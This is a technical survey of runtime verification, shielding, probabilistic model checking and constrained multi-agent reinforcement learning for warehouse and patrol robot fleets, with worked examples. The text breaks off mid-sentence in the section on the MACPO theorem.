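# Runtime verification and safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for robot fleets

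## Robot fleets, learned coordination and runtime verification

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each affecting what the others experience. Runtime verification checks a system's actual execution against a formal specification, a rule precise enough for a program to decide whether the system has broken it. Some researchers in warehouse robotics combine the two. A fleet of robots can learn ways of sharing the floor that nobody programmed, but training optimizes average results, and a warehouse operator also needs to know that no two robots will collide.

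Each robot drives beneath a shelf, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a person takes out the goods. The robot then carries the shelf back to an empty place. An unloaded robot can pass under standing shelves, but a loaded one has to keep to the aisles, so loaded traffic crowds into a few narrow lanes. Robots there can collide, meaning that two of them are in the same place at the same time. They can also block one another, when one stops in an aisle and those behind it wait until it moves. They can deadlock when two loaded robots meet head-on, each needs the spot where the other stands, and neither has room to back out. Preventing one failure can cause another, since robots that always stop for each other will not collide but may stay stuck face to face until a person removes them.

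Plain reinforcement learning gives no guarantee against any of this. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to exploration, since an agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and some of those actions are harmful. Penalties for unsafe actions help, but even a fully trained agent may choose one. The paper groups the remedies into changing the reward, adding a separate cost with a limit, and blocking unsafe actions as they come up.

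### The Markov game

The standard model of MARL is the Markov game, or stochastic game. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines it as a finite set of states, a starting state $s_0$, a finite set of actions for each agent, a transition function, a reward function $R^i$ for each agent $i$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. In a warehouse, a state records where every robot and shelf is, which way each robot faces and which shelves the workstations are waiting for.

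The transition function takes the joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$, the combination of actions that all robots take in the same step, and gives the probability of each next state. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of robots. With five actions per robot, two robots have 25 joint actions, four have 625, and twenty have about 95 trillion.

A policy $\pi^i$ is the rule by which agent $i$ chooses its next action; formally, it assigns a probability to each available action in each state. All the policies together make up the joint policy $\pi$, and the team return measures how good it is:

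$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{i=1}^{n} R^i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The formula adds up all robots' rewards at each step, multiplies the sum at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, adds the results over time, and takes the expected value. A collision enters this formula only if the designer has included it in the rewards. Even then, the collision penalty is one term in an average, and enough extra deliveries will outweigh it.

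Because the next state depends on the joint action, the safety of one robot's action depends on what the others do. Suppose two robots stand on either side of one free cell, and each can wait (0) or enter (1). The pairs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) are safe, and (1,1) is a crash. Adalat and colleagues use an abstract example with the same structure. Entering is safe for the left robot only if the right robot waits, and vice versa. A cautious rule could limit each robot to actions that are safe whatever the other does, but then neither could enter and the cell would stay free forever. In the example, the team gets the highest reward from (1,0), which the cautious rule forbids even though it is safe.

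In their survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also distinguish local from global properties. Avoiding a wall is a local property because it depends only on one robot's state, whereas keeping a safe distance from other robots is a global property because it depends on all the robots' positions.

The definition above also lets each policy read the whole state, which a robot with short-range sensors cannot do. A partially observable stochastic game is usually used to fix this. Schäfer, Storkey and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it so that each agent receives only an observation and chooses its action from its history of observations. They use two warehouse robots to illustrate how much the right teamwork depends on the floor plan. Both robots should go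 to the same side if all the shelves are there, but they should split up if there are shelves at both ends. A pair trained on one layout has to learn again for the other.

### RWARE, the warehouse benchmark

Much of the evidence on learned warehouse coordination comes from RWARE, a multi-robot warehouse simulator used as a benchmark. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (*Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) used it to test their own learning algorithm. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, 2020) then documented it in detail and compared nine algorithms on it and on other tasks.

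The warehouse is a grid with preset sizes of 10 by 11 cells ("tiny"), 10 by 20 ("small"), 16 by 20 ("medium") and 16 by 29 ("large"). Shelves stand in blocks separated by corridors, and each block has 16 shelves by default, arranged 8 by 2. The tiny warehouse has one row of three blocks, and the large one has three rows of five. The presets allow up to 20 robots, and an episode ends after 500 steps.

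At each step a robot takes one of five actions: move forward one cell, turn left, turn right, load or unload a shelf, or do nothing. RWARE's written descriptions list only the first four, although its code examples show an action set of size five. InstaDeep's *RobotWarehouse Environment*, the documentation of a later re-implementation, names all five. Robots cannot reverse, so to leave an aisle the way it came, a robot must turn twice before it can move, which matters a good deal when two robots meet head-on.

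The only reward is 1 for bringing a requested shelf to a goal cell. When a requested shelf arrives, the simulator adds another to the requests at random. By default there are as many open requests as robots; the "easy" setting doubles that number and the "hard" setting halves it. After a delivery, the robot still has to find an empty place for the shelf, without reward. Agents Lab's *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, an introduction by the benchmark's makers, recommends measuring team performance by the undiscounted sum of all robots' returns, which equals the number of deliveries.

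A robot that acts at random will almost never complete such a chain of actions, so it gets almost no signal to learn from. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) compares RWARE with a simpler benchmark that gives frequent rewards. Training took 30,000 steps on the simpler benchmark and more than 20 million on RWARE, where robots trained with default settings had learned nothing after 2 million. The two tasks differ too much for the ratio to be very informative, but the RWARE figure is of the same order of magnitude as the 40 million steps that Papoudakis and colleagues allowed for some of their algorithms. At one step per second, 20 million steps would take a real fleet about 231 days, and the robots would drive badly for most of that time. This is a strong practical argument for training in simulation, and it makes the simulator's handling of collisions very important.

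Each robot observes only the 3 by 3 square of cells centred on itself, unless the experimenter widens it. The observation is a list of 71 numbers. Eight describe the robot: its two coordinates, whether it carries a shelf, its heading (four numbers, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0), and whether it stands on a path where it may not put a shelf down. Seven more describe each of the nine cells, covering whether a robot is there, which way that robot faces, whether a shelf is there and whether that shelf is on request. Because a robot sees only one cell ahead, two robots facing each other across a single empty cell cannot observe each other, and both can move into that cell while acting reasonably on what they observe.

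### Collisions in the simulator

Robots in RWARE do not crash into each other. When two or more try to enter the same cell, the simulator lets one in and cancels the other moves. According to the package description on PyPI, *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)*, priority goes to a robot that is itself blocking others, and otherwise the choice is arbitrary. This rule is meant to keep traffic moving. A robot whose move is cancelled loses one step, but the reward does not change.

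A "collision" in RWARE is therefore a counted event, such as a conflict between intended moves, and not a physical impact. Different experimenters may count different events. The simulators differ too. In InstaDeep's version, the episode ends as soon as one robot collides with another, and the team loses any deliveries it might still have made. Training in that version therefore discourages conflicts much more strongly than training in the original, which hardly discourages them at all, so collision figures from the two are not comparable.

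A low count can also mislead on its own. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, recorded cancelled movements in RWARE for two well-known algorithms, MAPPO and IPPO. IPPO trains each robot independently. MAPPO gives the learning process a view of the joint state during training, after which each robot acts on its own observations. In the small warehouse with four robots, over five training runs each, MAPPO had a cancelled-movement rate of 0.0016 and IPPO one of 0.0227, some fourteen times higher. On those figures alone MAPPO looks like the careful driver. But the MAPPO robots made 0.120 deliveries per episode and the IPPO robots 2.708. The MAPPO fleet was hardly doing any work, and robots that do not work seldom get in each other's way. (Neither figure is impressive for four robots with 500 steps each.)

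### Safety and liveness

The requirement that the idle fleet meets and the one that it fails are of different logical types. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, can express both. In linear temporal logic, a widely used version, $\mathsf{G}$ means "always", $\mathsf{F}$ means "eventually" and $\mathsf{X}$ means "in the next step". The safety rule against collisions is then

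$$\mathsf{G} \bigwedge_{i<j} \neg(\text{cell}_i = \text{cell}_j)$$

which reads: at every step, for every pair of robots, the two are not in the same cell. A liveness rule for deliveries is

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{requested}_k \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{delivered}_k)$$

or: whenever a workstation requests shelf $k$, shelf $k$ eventually arrives. A fleet that never leaves its starting cells satisfies the collision rule and breaks the delivery rule.

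In practice, safety and liveness properties differ in the evidence that can show a violation. A finite stretch of behaviour is enough to show that a safety property has been violated. Once two robots have shared a cell, for example, nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. Logicians call such a stretch a bad prefix. A liveness property has no bad prefix, because however long a shelf has been delayed, it might still arrive. This makes it impossible to confirm a deadlock from a log alone, since a log of robots standing still looks the same whether they are stuck for good or about to move. With a finite mathematical model, one can settle the question by searching for a loop of states in which the delivery never happens.

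Engineers often avoid this problem by setting a deadline. "Every requested shelf arrives within 500 steps" is a safety property, because a violation is certain once 500 steps pass without the shelf arriving. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. However, someone has to choose the deadline. If it is too short, ordinary congestion counts as a violation, and if it is too long, the alarm comes only after the aisle has been blocked for most of a shift.

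### A monitor at work on four steps

A monitor is a small automaton that reads an execution step by step and reports a violation of the specification. Adalat and colleagues use a monitor with a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states on each input, and a set of bad states that the automaton can never leave. It reaches a bad state exactly when the input so far is a bad prefix.

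For the rule "no two robots in the same cell" two states suffice, *ok* and *bad*. The monitor starts in *ok*. At each step it receives one fact, whether any two robots share a cell. If not, *ok* stays *ok*. If so, *ok* changes to *bad*. From *bad* every input leads back to *bad*. Now let robot A drive east along an aisle and robot B drive west along the same aisle, with cells written as (column, row):

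| Step | Robot A | Robot B | Same cell? | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,4) | (6,4) | no | ok |
| 2 | (3,4) | (5,4) | no | ok |
| 3 | (4,4) | (4,4) | yes | bad |
| 4 | (5,4) | (3,4) | no | bad |

At step 2 the robots are two cells apart, and each robot's 3 by 3 view is just too small to include the other. The monitor can't help them avoid the violation, because it only reports what has already happened. It reports the violation at step 3. At step 4 the robots are apart again, but the monitor stays in *bad* because the rule must hold at every step.

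The monitor can also miss a collision if the rule is incomplete. If robot B starts one cell closer, at (5,4), the robots are side by side in (3,4) and (4,4) at step 2 and have swapped places at step 3. They have driven through each other, but the monitor is still in *ok* because they did not share a cell at any step. To rule this out, the specification needs a second clause forbidding any two robots from swapping cells between consecutive steps, and the monitor then has to store the previous positions.

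The original trace could not occur in RWARE, because the simulator would have let one robot into (4,4) and held the other back. A monitor that checks RWARE positions against this rule will stay in *ok* for every policy, so its verdict is evidence about the simulator's own traffic rule rather than the policy. A useful monitor for RWARE has to check the moves that the robots attempt.

### Four kinds of checking

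People use overlapping names for several ways of holding a fleet to such a rule. The conference tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lists model checking, runtime verification and safe reinforcement learning with shields as separate research areas, and the distinction is useful.

Model checking, done before operation, exhaustively computes whether a mathematical model satisfies a temporal-logic formula. For the collision rule, it considers every sequence of moves the model allows, including those no test run would reach, and it can decide liveness as well as safety. The result applies only to the model, so if real robots skid and the modelled ones do not, the proof does not cover skidding. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of robots. One robot in RWARE's tiny warehouse can be in any of 110 cells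 with any of four headings, which gives 440 states. Two robots have up to 193,600 and four have up to about 37 billion, not counting shelf positions. This growth motivates abstraction, which uses a smaller model that keeps only the features needed to decide whether the specification holds.

The two-state automaton monitored an execution. This kind of monitoring needs a reliable record of positions but no model of the warehouse, and it takes little computation per step even for a large fleet. Twenty robots, for example, require 190 pairwise comparisons. However, it checks only the execution that took place, so a log with no violations on Monday does not prove that the fleet will operate safely on Tuesday.

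A shield is a component derived from a specification that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the robots carry them out. Könighofer and colleagues describe two ways to add one. A pre-shield gives the learning agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Either could have made one robot wait between steps 2 and 3 of the trace. A shield has to look ahead, because an action that is harmless now may lead to a position from which a crash is unavoidable. Looking ahead requires a model, and the shield's guarantee holds relative to that model, as with model checking. Könighofer and colleagues also call shielding runtime enforcement, which is easily confused with runtime verification but differs in that the shield changes what the robots do.

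Finally, one can model-check a model that is kept up to date with the running system. A program revises the model using new information from sensors or logs, and the model checker runs again. This can reasonably be called checking "at runtime" because it happens while the system operates, but it still checks a model, and the result covers all of that model's behaviours.

Liu and Li (2024), in *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems*, use "runtime verification" to mean checking a runtime model. In their runtime verification stage, they describe a multi-robot warehouse as a Markov game with safety constraints and check it with PRISM-games, a model checker for games. When the model fails a requirement, they use the sequence of states and actions that violated it to refine the model, then check again. This stage does not monitor the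 actions of trained robots, so passing the check is evidence about the model, and claims about the trained fleet's behaviour need separate evidence.

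## Verifying an abstract model before the robots learn

In 2021, before Liu and Li's work, groups at the University of York and Imperial College London each published a method for checking a model of a robot team before training the robots. Both groups called their method assured multi-agent reinforcement learning, and both extended an earlier York technique for a single agent. In both methods, an engineer describes the task as a small model, and a model checker finds a plan for the team that meets the requirements in that model. The robots then learn the details of the job while keeping to the plan.

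### Requirements with probabilities

Linear temporal logic can state that robots never collide, but on a slippery floor there may be no policy that guarantees it. Both groups therefore write their requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts bounds on probabilities. Its central formula is

$$\mathsf{P}_{\le p}[\varphi]$$

The formula $\mathsf{P}_{\le p}[\varphi]$ is true in a state if the behaviour $\varphi$, starting from that state, occurs with probability at most $p$. The sign can also be $<$, $\ge$ or $>$. The behaviour can use "next", "until" and "until, within $n$ steps", and "eventually", written $\mathsf{F}$, is a special case of "until". For example, "the probability of ever colliding is at most 0.01" becomes $\mathsf{P}_{\le 0.01}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{crash}]$. An extension adds an operator $\mathsf{R}$, which bounds the expected total of some quantity, such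 as the energy that the robots use before they finish.

To see how a model checker decides such a formula, take two robots that have to pass each other at a junction. The model has four states. The robots are *apart*, they are *close*, they have *passed*, or they have had a *crash*. The last two states are final. When the robots are apart, they can approach slowly or fast:

| From | Choice | To apart | To close | To passed | To crash |
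|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apart | slow | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| apart | fast | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| close | none | 0.50 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Let $x_A$ and $x_C$ be the probabilities of ever reaching *crash* from *apart* and from *close*. If the robots always approach slowly, then

$$x_A = 0.1\,x_C, \qquad x_C = 0.5\,x_A + 0.08$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $x_C = 0.08/0.95 \approx 0.0842$, so $x_A \approx 0.0084$ and the requirement holds. If the robots always approach fast, $x_A \approx 0.0178$ and it fails.

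A model like this, with choices and probabilities but only one decision-maker, is a Markov decision process. A model checker can check whether the bound holds for every way of choosing, and here it does not. It can also find a way of choosing that meets the bound, and here it will return "always slow". This second use is called policy synthesis, and the York group calls the underlying computation quantitative verification.

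This bound applies to a single encounter. Over 100 independent encounters, the chance of at least one crash is about 57%, so a limit of 0.01 per encounter would be far too loose for a busy warehouse.

### York's patrol robots

Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the three-stage York method in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, using two simulated robots patrolling a nuclear plant. The robots had to visit each of six rooms at least three times without emptying their batteries. Room 4 was highly radioactive, and the risk of damage there depended on the route. Entering and leaving by Hallway A took 30 seconds with a risk of 0.03, while using Hallway D both ways took 46 seconds with a risk of 0.07.

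In the first stage, the engineer builds an abstract Markov decision process of the task. The patrol model records which room each robot is in and whether the robots have visited each room zero, one, two, or at least three times, which gives at most 147,456 combinations. The model leaves out travel times, exact routes and movement inside rooms. It assumes the longest distance between two rooms when calculating battery use. A typical line in the model allows robot 1 to go from room 0 to room 1 if room 1 still needs visits, adds one to that room's count and records 3 units of energy use.

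The second stage is policy synthesis with the model checker PRISM. The group set three bounds:

- The robots complete all visits with probability at least 0.80.
- The battery level does not drop below 0.35.
- The accumulated risk of damage is at most 0.20.

PRISM then searched for a policy that met these bounds and kept battery use and risk as low as possible. If several policies qualify, the engineer picks one. If none does, the engineer has to change the model or the requirements.

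The example uses simpler mathematics than the logic allows. In the published lines of the model, every move succeeds with probability 1, and a program that Riley later wrote to generate such models does the same. Probability appears only in the risk numbers, which PRISM adds up. Three visits to room 4 by the safest route total 0.09. If the visits are independent, the true probability of damage is $1 - 0.97^3 \approx 0.087$, so adding the risks slightly overestimates it.

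In the third stage, the robots learn in a more detailed simulator, and the policy from PRISM limits their actions. In the experiment, each robot had two rooms to itself and shared two others with its partner. The robots used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. They trained for 200 episodes and explored with probability 0.5.

Riley and colleagues also trained a pair without these limits. That pair needed more than 150 episodes to complete the patrol reliably, and one robot often drained its battery. Its final policy completed the visits with the lowest possible risk but violated the battery requirement. The constrained pair learned the patrol sooner, never exceeded the accepted risk, and kept its batteries above the limit from very early on. The group did not use physical robots, although the simulator can control them.

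Riley's doctoral thesis, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (2022), repeated the test on larger maps, with five training runs for each setting. On a map with eight places to visit and a 10% limit on the risk of damage, unconstrained robots broke the limit repeatedly, even late in training, while constrained robots stayed at about 7% throughout. This is good evidence that the constrained robots kept to the permitted routes, but weaker evidence that they were safe. The measured risk is a sum of per-route risks that the modeller had assigned, so the result would have looked the same even if one of those numbers had been wrong.

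On a second map, Riley tried three learning algorithms under the same kind of constraint, with a 20% limit on the risk of damage:

| Algorithm | Battery left at the end | Final risk | Last episode with an empty battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 64% | 15% | 130 |
| Team-Q, in which robots learn values for joint actions | 51% | 10% | 60 |
| WoLF-PHC, in which robots learn action probabilities | 68% | 11% | 100 |

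All three stayed within the limit on damage, but the constrained robots still ran out of battery during training. The 2021 paper counts an empty battery as a safety failure, because someone might have to enter a radioactive building to fetch the robot, while the thesis treats battery life as something the robots improve as they learn. The batteries probably ran out because PRISM had checked one particular sequence of moves, but the limits drawn from it let the robots make those moves in any order, which could waste energy.

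The thesis also applied the method to deep learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Three agents had to collect at least six of nine flags in a building while keeping the accumulated probability of detection by cameras below 30%. PRISM found a plan for collecting seven flags. The agents learned with PPO, a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In all five runs they learned to collect seven flags and stayed under the 30% limit. It is unclear how long this took, because the thesis gives the length of training as 1,400 episodes but later describes behaviour in episode 17,300.

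### Imperial College's abstract Markov game

An engineer wrote the York model by hand, and nobody proved that its results also hold in the detailed simulator. In *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (2021), El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León set out to generate the abstract model automatically and prove that its results carry over to the simulator.

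In the test task, three agents collect six flags in a building with cameras and then go to a goal area. An agent caught by a camera is out. The chance of being caught depends on how the agent crosses the camera's view. Between rooms C and E, for example, it is 0.21 for a direct crossing, 0.14 for a partly hidden one and 0.07 for a hidden one. The detailed game has about 820 million states with three agents, compared with about 15,000 with one.

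An abstract Markov game shrinks such a game in two ways. It merges detailed states into groups, and it replaces single actions with options. An option is a course of action lasting several steps, such as "go to room C", with a rule for where it can start, a policy to follow and a rule for when it ends. The agents choose their next options together, once all of them have finished the current ones. If $\bar s$ and $\bar s'$ are two groups and $\vec o$ is a joint option, the probability of going from one to the other is

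$$\bar P(\bar s, \vec o, \bar s') = \sum_{s \in \bar s} w_s \sum_{s' \in \bar s'} P(s, \vec o, s')$$

Here the weight $w_s$ is the share that the detailed state $s$ contributes to its group.

This average can hide a danger. Suppose a group contains ten equally weighted aisle cells, nine dry and one wet, and a robot crashes with probability 0.02 when leaving the wet cell but never when leaving a dry one. The abstract game would assign a risk of 0.002 to all ten cells, which is too high for the dry cells and ten times too low for the wet one.

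To rule this out, the method requires the two games to be related by a stutter bisimulation. Two states may share a group only if they have the same labels and if, for every joint action available in either state, the other has an option that leads to each group with the same probability. Labels are the facts used in the requirements, such as "agent 2 is caught". "Stutter" refers to steps that change no label. For example, a robot can drive ten cells down an aisle in the detailed game while the abstract game takes one step.

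The algorithm that builds the abstract game first groups all states with the same labels. If a state has a transition that another state in its group cannot match, the algorithm splits the group, and it repeats this until no such transition is left. In the aisle example, a robot cannot leave the wet cell without risk, so the wet cell cannot match the transitions of a dry cell, and the algorithm separates it from the others.

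El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that if two games are related in this way, any formula in the weak fragment of PCTL is true in both or false in both. The weak fragment leaves out "next" and "within $n$ steps". A requirement that a shelf eventually arrives with high probability can therefore be verified on the abstract model, but a requirement that it arrives within 500 steps cannot, because one abstract step can stand for any number of real steps.

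The full condition would also force the agents to finish their options in the same step, which makes learning difficult. During training, the method uses a looser condition that lets each agent finish in its own time, and a second theorem identifies which formulas still carry over. These include formulas about a single agent and "eventually" formulas about the whole team, so $\mathsf{P}_{\le 0.01}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{crash}]$ is covered if "crash" is one of the labels. The theorem does not cover some "until" formulas that mix agents, such as "robot 1 stays out of the aisle until robot 2 has left it".

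The main limitation is that the algorithm needs the complete detailed game as input, including all its transition probabilities. Someone has to know the environment well to supply this, although the paper presents the method as one for agents in an unknown environment. For the test task, the group used the room layout and the upper and lower bounds on the cameras' detection probabilities.

From these they built two versions of the abstract game, a worst case in which every crossing is direct and a best case in which every crossing is hidden. They generated 1,000 joint policies and used the model checker Storm to test the safety requirements in the worst case and the performance requirements in the best case. Only one policy met them all. The agents then trained with deep Q-learning while a shield blocked any action that departed from this policy. The group trained the agents five times and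 tested each final policy 10,000 times:

| Requirement | Bound | Storm's result | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 caught | below 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 caught | below 0.30 | 0.297 | 0.118 |
| Agent 3 caught | below 0.30 | 0.176 | 0.052 |
| All agents reach the goal | at least 0.80 | 0.839 | 0.838 |
| Expected team reward | at least 7 | 7.80 | 7.70 |

The agents were caught much less often than the worst case allowed, probably because they had learned to use the hidden crossings. In the best-case model, agent 2 reaches the goal with probability 0.884 and is caught with probability 0.116, very close to the measured 0.118. The worst-case model has no hidden crossings, so it is not bisimilar to the detailed game. The safety argument in this experiment therefore seems to depend more on overestimating the danger than on the theorem.

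Agent 3 reached the goal in 87.4% of test episodes, somewhat below the 94.2% that the best-case model predicted. It was caught in 5.2% and did neither in the remaining 7.4%, much as a warehouse robot might avoid a crash but fail to deliver. El Mqirmi and colleagues suggest that the agents fell short because they had seldom practised what to do after a teammate was caught.

The group also trained agents without the shield, and these reached an "unsafe" state in 61% of training episodes. "Unsafe" here means any departure from the chosen policy, even one that does not end in capture. After training, these agents did almost as well as the shielded ones, with a team reward of 7.55. The group tested all the agents without the shield, including those trained with it. Without the shield, nothing prevents a neural network from departing from the verified policy, so the evidence for safety after training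 comes from the test episodes, not the proof.

### When the model leaves something out

In both methods, the guarantee reaches the trained robots only if the abstract model keeps every transition that matters for safety. In the junction example, omitting one unlikely transition is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the floor is sometimes wet, and a robot approaching slowly skids straight into the other with probability 0.002, but the engineer did not know this and left it out. The correct equation is then $x_A = 0.1\,x_C + 0.002$, which gives $x_A \approx 0.0105$. The requirement fails, even though the model checker correctly computed 0.0084 from the model it had.

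A transition can go missing when someone first describes the real floor in a detailed model or simulator, or when someone shrinks that description into an abstract model. The Imperial theorem covers the second step. But if the detailed game treats the wet cell as dry, the algorithm will correctly merge that cell with its neighbours, and the abstract model will omit the danger. The York method has no proof for either step, and Riley and colleagues warn that its guarantees may not hold if the abstract model does not capture the problem. Their only built-in protection is to assume the worst where they can, as they did for the battery.

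York's abstract patrol model omits the routes and timing that determine whether two robots collide. Each step in the published model also moves only one robot, so no formula about the model could describe a crash between two robots entering a doorway at the same moment. Riley mentions that a safety requirement might cover collisions, but the requirements in the thesis's case studies concern radiation, cameras and unstable floors. A warehouse model would have to either keep the robots' individual cells, which makes it grow very quickly, or reserve whole aisles for single robots. The second approach, which resembles York's division of rooms, would leave only the junctions and shared aisles to check.

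Riley's thesis describes two ways to deal with a wrong model. One is partial policy reuse, which reduces how much the robots must relearn after a correction. When an engineer notices that the model is wrong, PRISM computes a new plan, and a program compares it with the old one. Where the two plans agree, the robots keep what they have learned. Riley tested this on two robots searching a damaged building for flags, with a 20% limit on the risk of damage. After two new passages opened and others became blocked, robots that started learning again from nothing took about 450 episodes to find all six flags and 1,000 to do so reliably. Robots that kept part of their learning took 150 and 350. The method saves less training when the plan changes more, works only for learners that store their estimates in tables, and offers no protection until someone notices the error.

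The other response, adaptive constraints, lets the robots correct the model themselves. They compare what they observe with a simple table of rooms, passages, goals and risks. If something differs, they keep to the unaffected areas while PRISM checks an updated model and a program chooses a new plan. In the same damaged building, with no warning of the changes, the robots were collecting all six flags within the risk limit by the end of all five runs. Riley estimates that this took more than six times as much training as partial policy reuse. In a preliminary test with deep learning, agents that began with a map of four of the nine rooms extended it as they explored.

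Adaptive constraints work only if the robots can perceive risks. In the deep-learning test, the agents' sensors read a name tag on each camera and goal. A wet patch on a warehouse floor has no tag, so a robot might detect it only when it skids.

The 2021 experiments are now best read as early demonstrations on tasks with two or three agents. York's work continued through several papers to Riley's December 2022 thesis, which still lists the growth of the model with each added robot among the main limitations. Belardinelli later worked with Adalat and Hamel-De le Court on the 2026 paper about contract-based shielding. Liu and Li's 2024 warehouse framework replaces York's single decision-maker with a game between robots. It replaces PCTL with rPATL, a logic that can also describe what groups of robots can achieve together.

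## Training under cost limits

The York and Imperial methods keep robots to a plan that a model checker found before training. Constrained training needs neither a plan nor a model of the floor. The designer chooses a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and sets a limit on its expected total. The robots look for the policy with the highest return that stays within the limit. *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) presents two algorithms for this, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which researchers were still using as baselines in 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), contains the proofs and experimental settings. Liu and Li train their warehouse robots with a related algorithm, SCPO.

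### The constrained Markov game

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game in which each agent $i$ also has a cost function $C^i$ and a limit $d^i$. (The definition allows several costs per agent, but one is enough to explain the method.) All agents share one reward, and the task is

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C^i(s_t, a_t^i)\right] \le d^i \ \text{ for every agent } i$$

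A robot's cost here depends on the state and its own action, but not on what the other robots do in the same step. This makes it hard to penalize some collisions, such as when two robots enter the same free cell. A designer can instead record the collision in the next state and assign the cost to both robots there.

The discount factor also weakens the limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in the group's experiments, a crash at step 230 counts as only $0.99^{230} \approx 0.099$. A limit of 0.1, taken literally, would allow one crash in every episode if it came at step 230 or later. The pseudocode for MAPPO-Lagrangian averages the estimated future cost over all steps of an episode. This gives late crashes more weight, but the algorithm then compares the limit with a different quantity from the one in the definition.

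### How MACPO updates the policies

In each round of MACPO, the robots run their current policies for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm then updates the policies one at a time in random order. It relies on reward and cost advantages. An action's reward advantage is the expected return from taking it now minus the expected return from following the current policy. Its cost advantage is the same difference in expected cost.

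Updating in sequence keeps the robots from spoiling each other's improvements. Suppose the two robots at the free cell earn the team 1 if exactly one of them enters and lose it 1 if both do. Both start by waiting. Either robot could earn the team 1 by entering alone, so if they updated at the same time, both would enter and the team would lose 1. If robot 1 updates first, it learns to enter. Robot 2 then evaluates its actions given robot 1's new policy. Entering would now turn the team's gain of 1 into a loss of 1, so robot 2 keeps waiting.

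In general, the advantage of a joint action is a sum of single-robot terms:

$$A(s, a^1, \dots, a^n) = \sum_{h=1}^{n} A^h(s, a^1, \dots, a^{h-1}; a^h)$$

Term $h$ is the advantage of robot $h$'s action given the actions of the robots before it. If no term is negative, the joint action is at least as good as the current policy. After each update, the algorithm reweights the old episodes instead of running new ones, based on how much more or less likely the updated robots are to repeat their recorded actions.

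Each policy is a neural network. To find the change $x$ in one robot's network weights, MACPO solves

$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad e + b^\top x \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x \le \delta$$

The vector $g$ is the direction in which the reward advantage rises fastest, and $b$ is the same for the cost advantage. The current cost minus the limit is $e = J_C^i(\pi) - d^i$, which is negative when the cost is below the limit. The last condition, the trust region, limits how much the robot's action probabilities may change in one round, because episodes from the old policy are unreliable evidence about a very different one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change and is zero for identical policies. The matrix $H$ approximates how the divergence grows as the weights change.

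The solution has the form $x = \eta H^{-1}(g - \mu b)$, where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. If the cost limit does not constrain the step, $\mu$ is zero and the robot follows the reward. Otherwise, $\mu$ turns the step away from directions that increase cost.

A policy with a single weight shows the possible outcomes. Let $g = b = H = 1$ and $\delta = 0.005$, so that the trust region allows a change of up to 0.1 either way:

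| Current cost | What the limit requires | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 below the limit | a rise of at most 0.03 | +0.03 |
| 0.02 above the limit | a fall of at least 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.20 above the limit | a fall of at least 0.20, outside the trust region | −0.10 |

In the last row no permitted step satisfies the limit, so MACPO makes a recovery step that ignores reward and only reduces cost:

$$x = -\alpha^j \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

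The square root scales the step to reach the edge of the trust region. After this step, the robot in the example is still 0.10 above its limit and needs another round.

Because these formulas are approximations, a full step may be worse than they predict. MACPO therefore uses a backtracking line search, which checks the full step against the collected episodes. If the estimated reward does not improve or the estimated cost exceeds the limit, the search shortens the step by a fixed factor and checks again. The factor $\alpha^j$ in the recovery step is the total shortening after $j$ attempts.

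### The theorem and its approximations

Gu and colleagues prove that in every round $k$ of an idealised version of this algorithm, the return does not fall, $J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_k)$, and every robot stays within its cost limit, $J_C^i(\pi_k) \le d^i$. The proof requires the first policy to satisfy the limits, although the pseudocode permits an unsafe start.

The cost half rests on a bound for any new joint policy $\bar\pi$:

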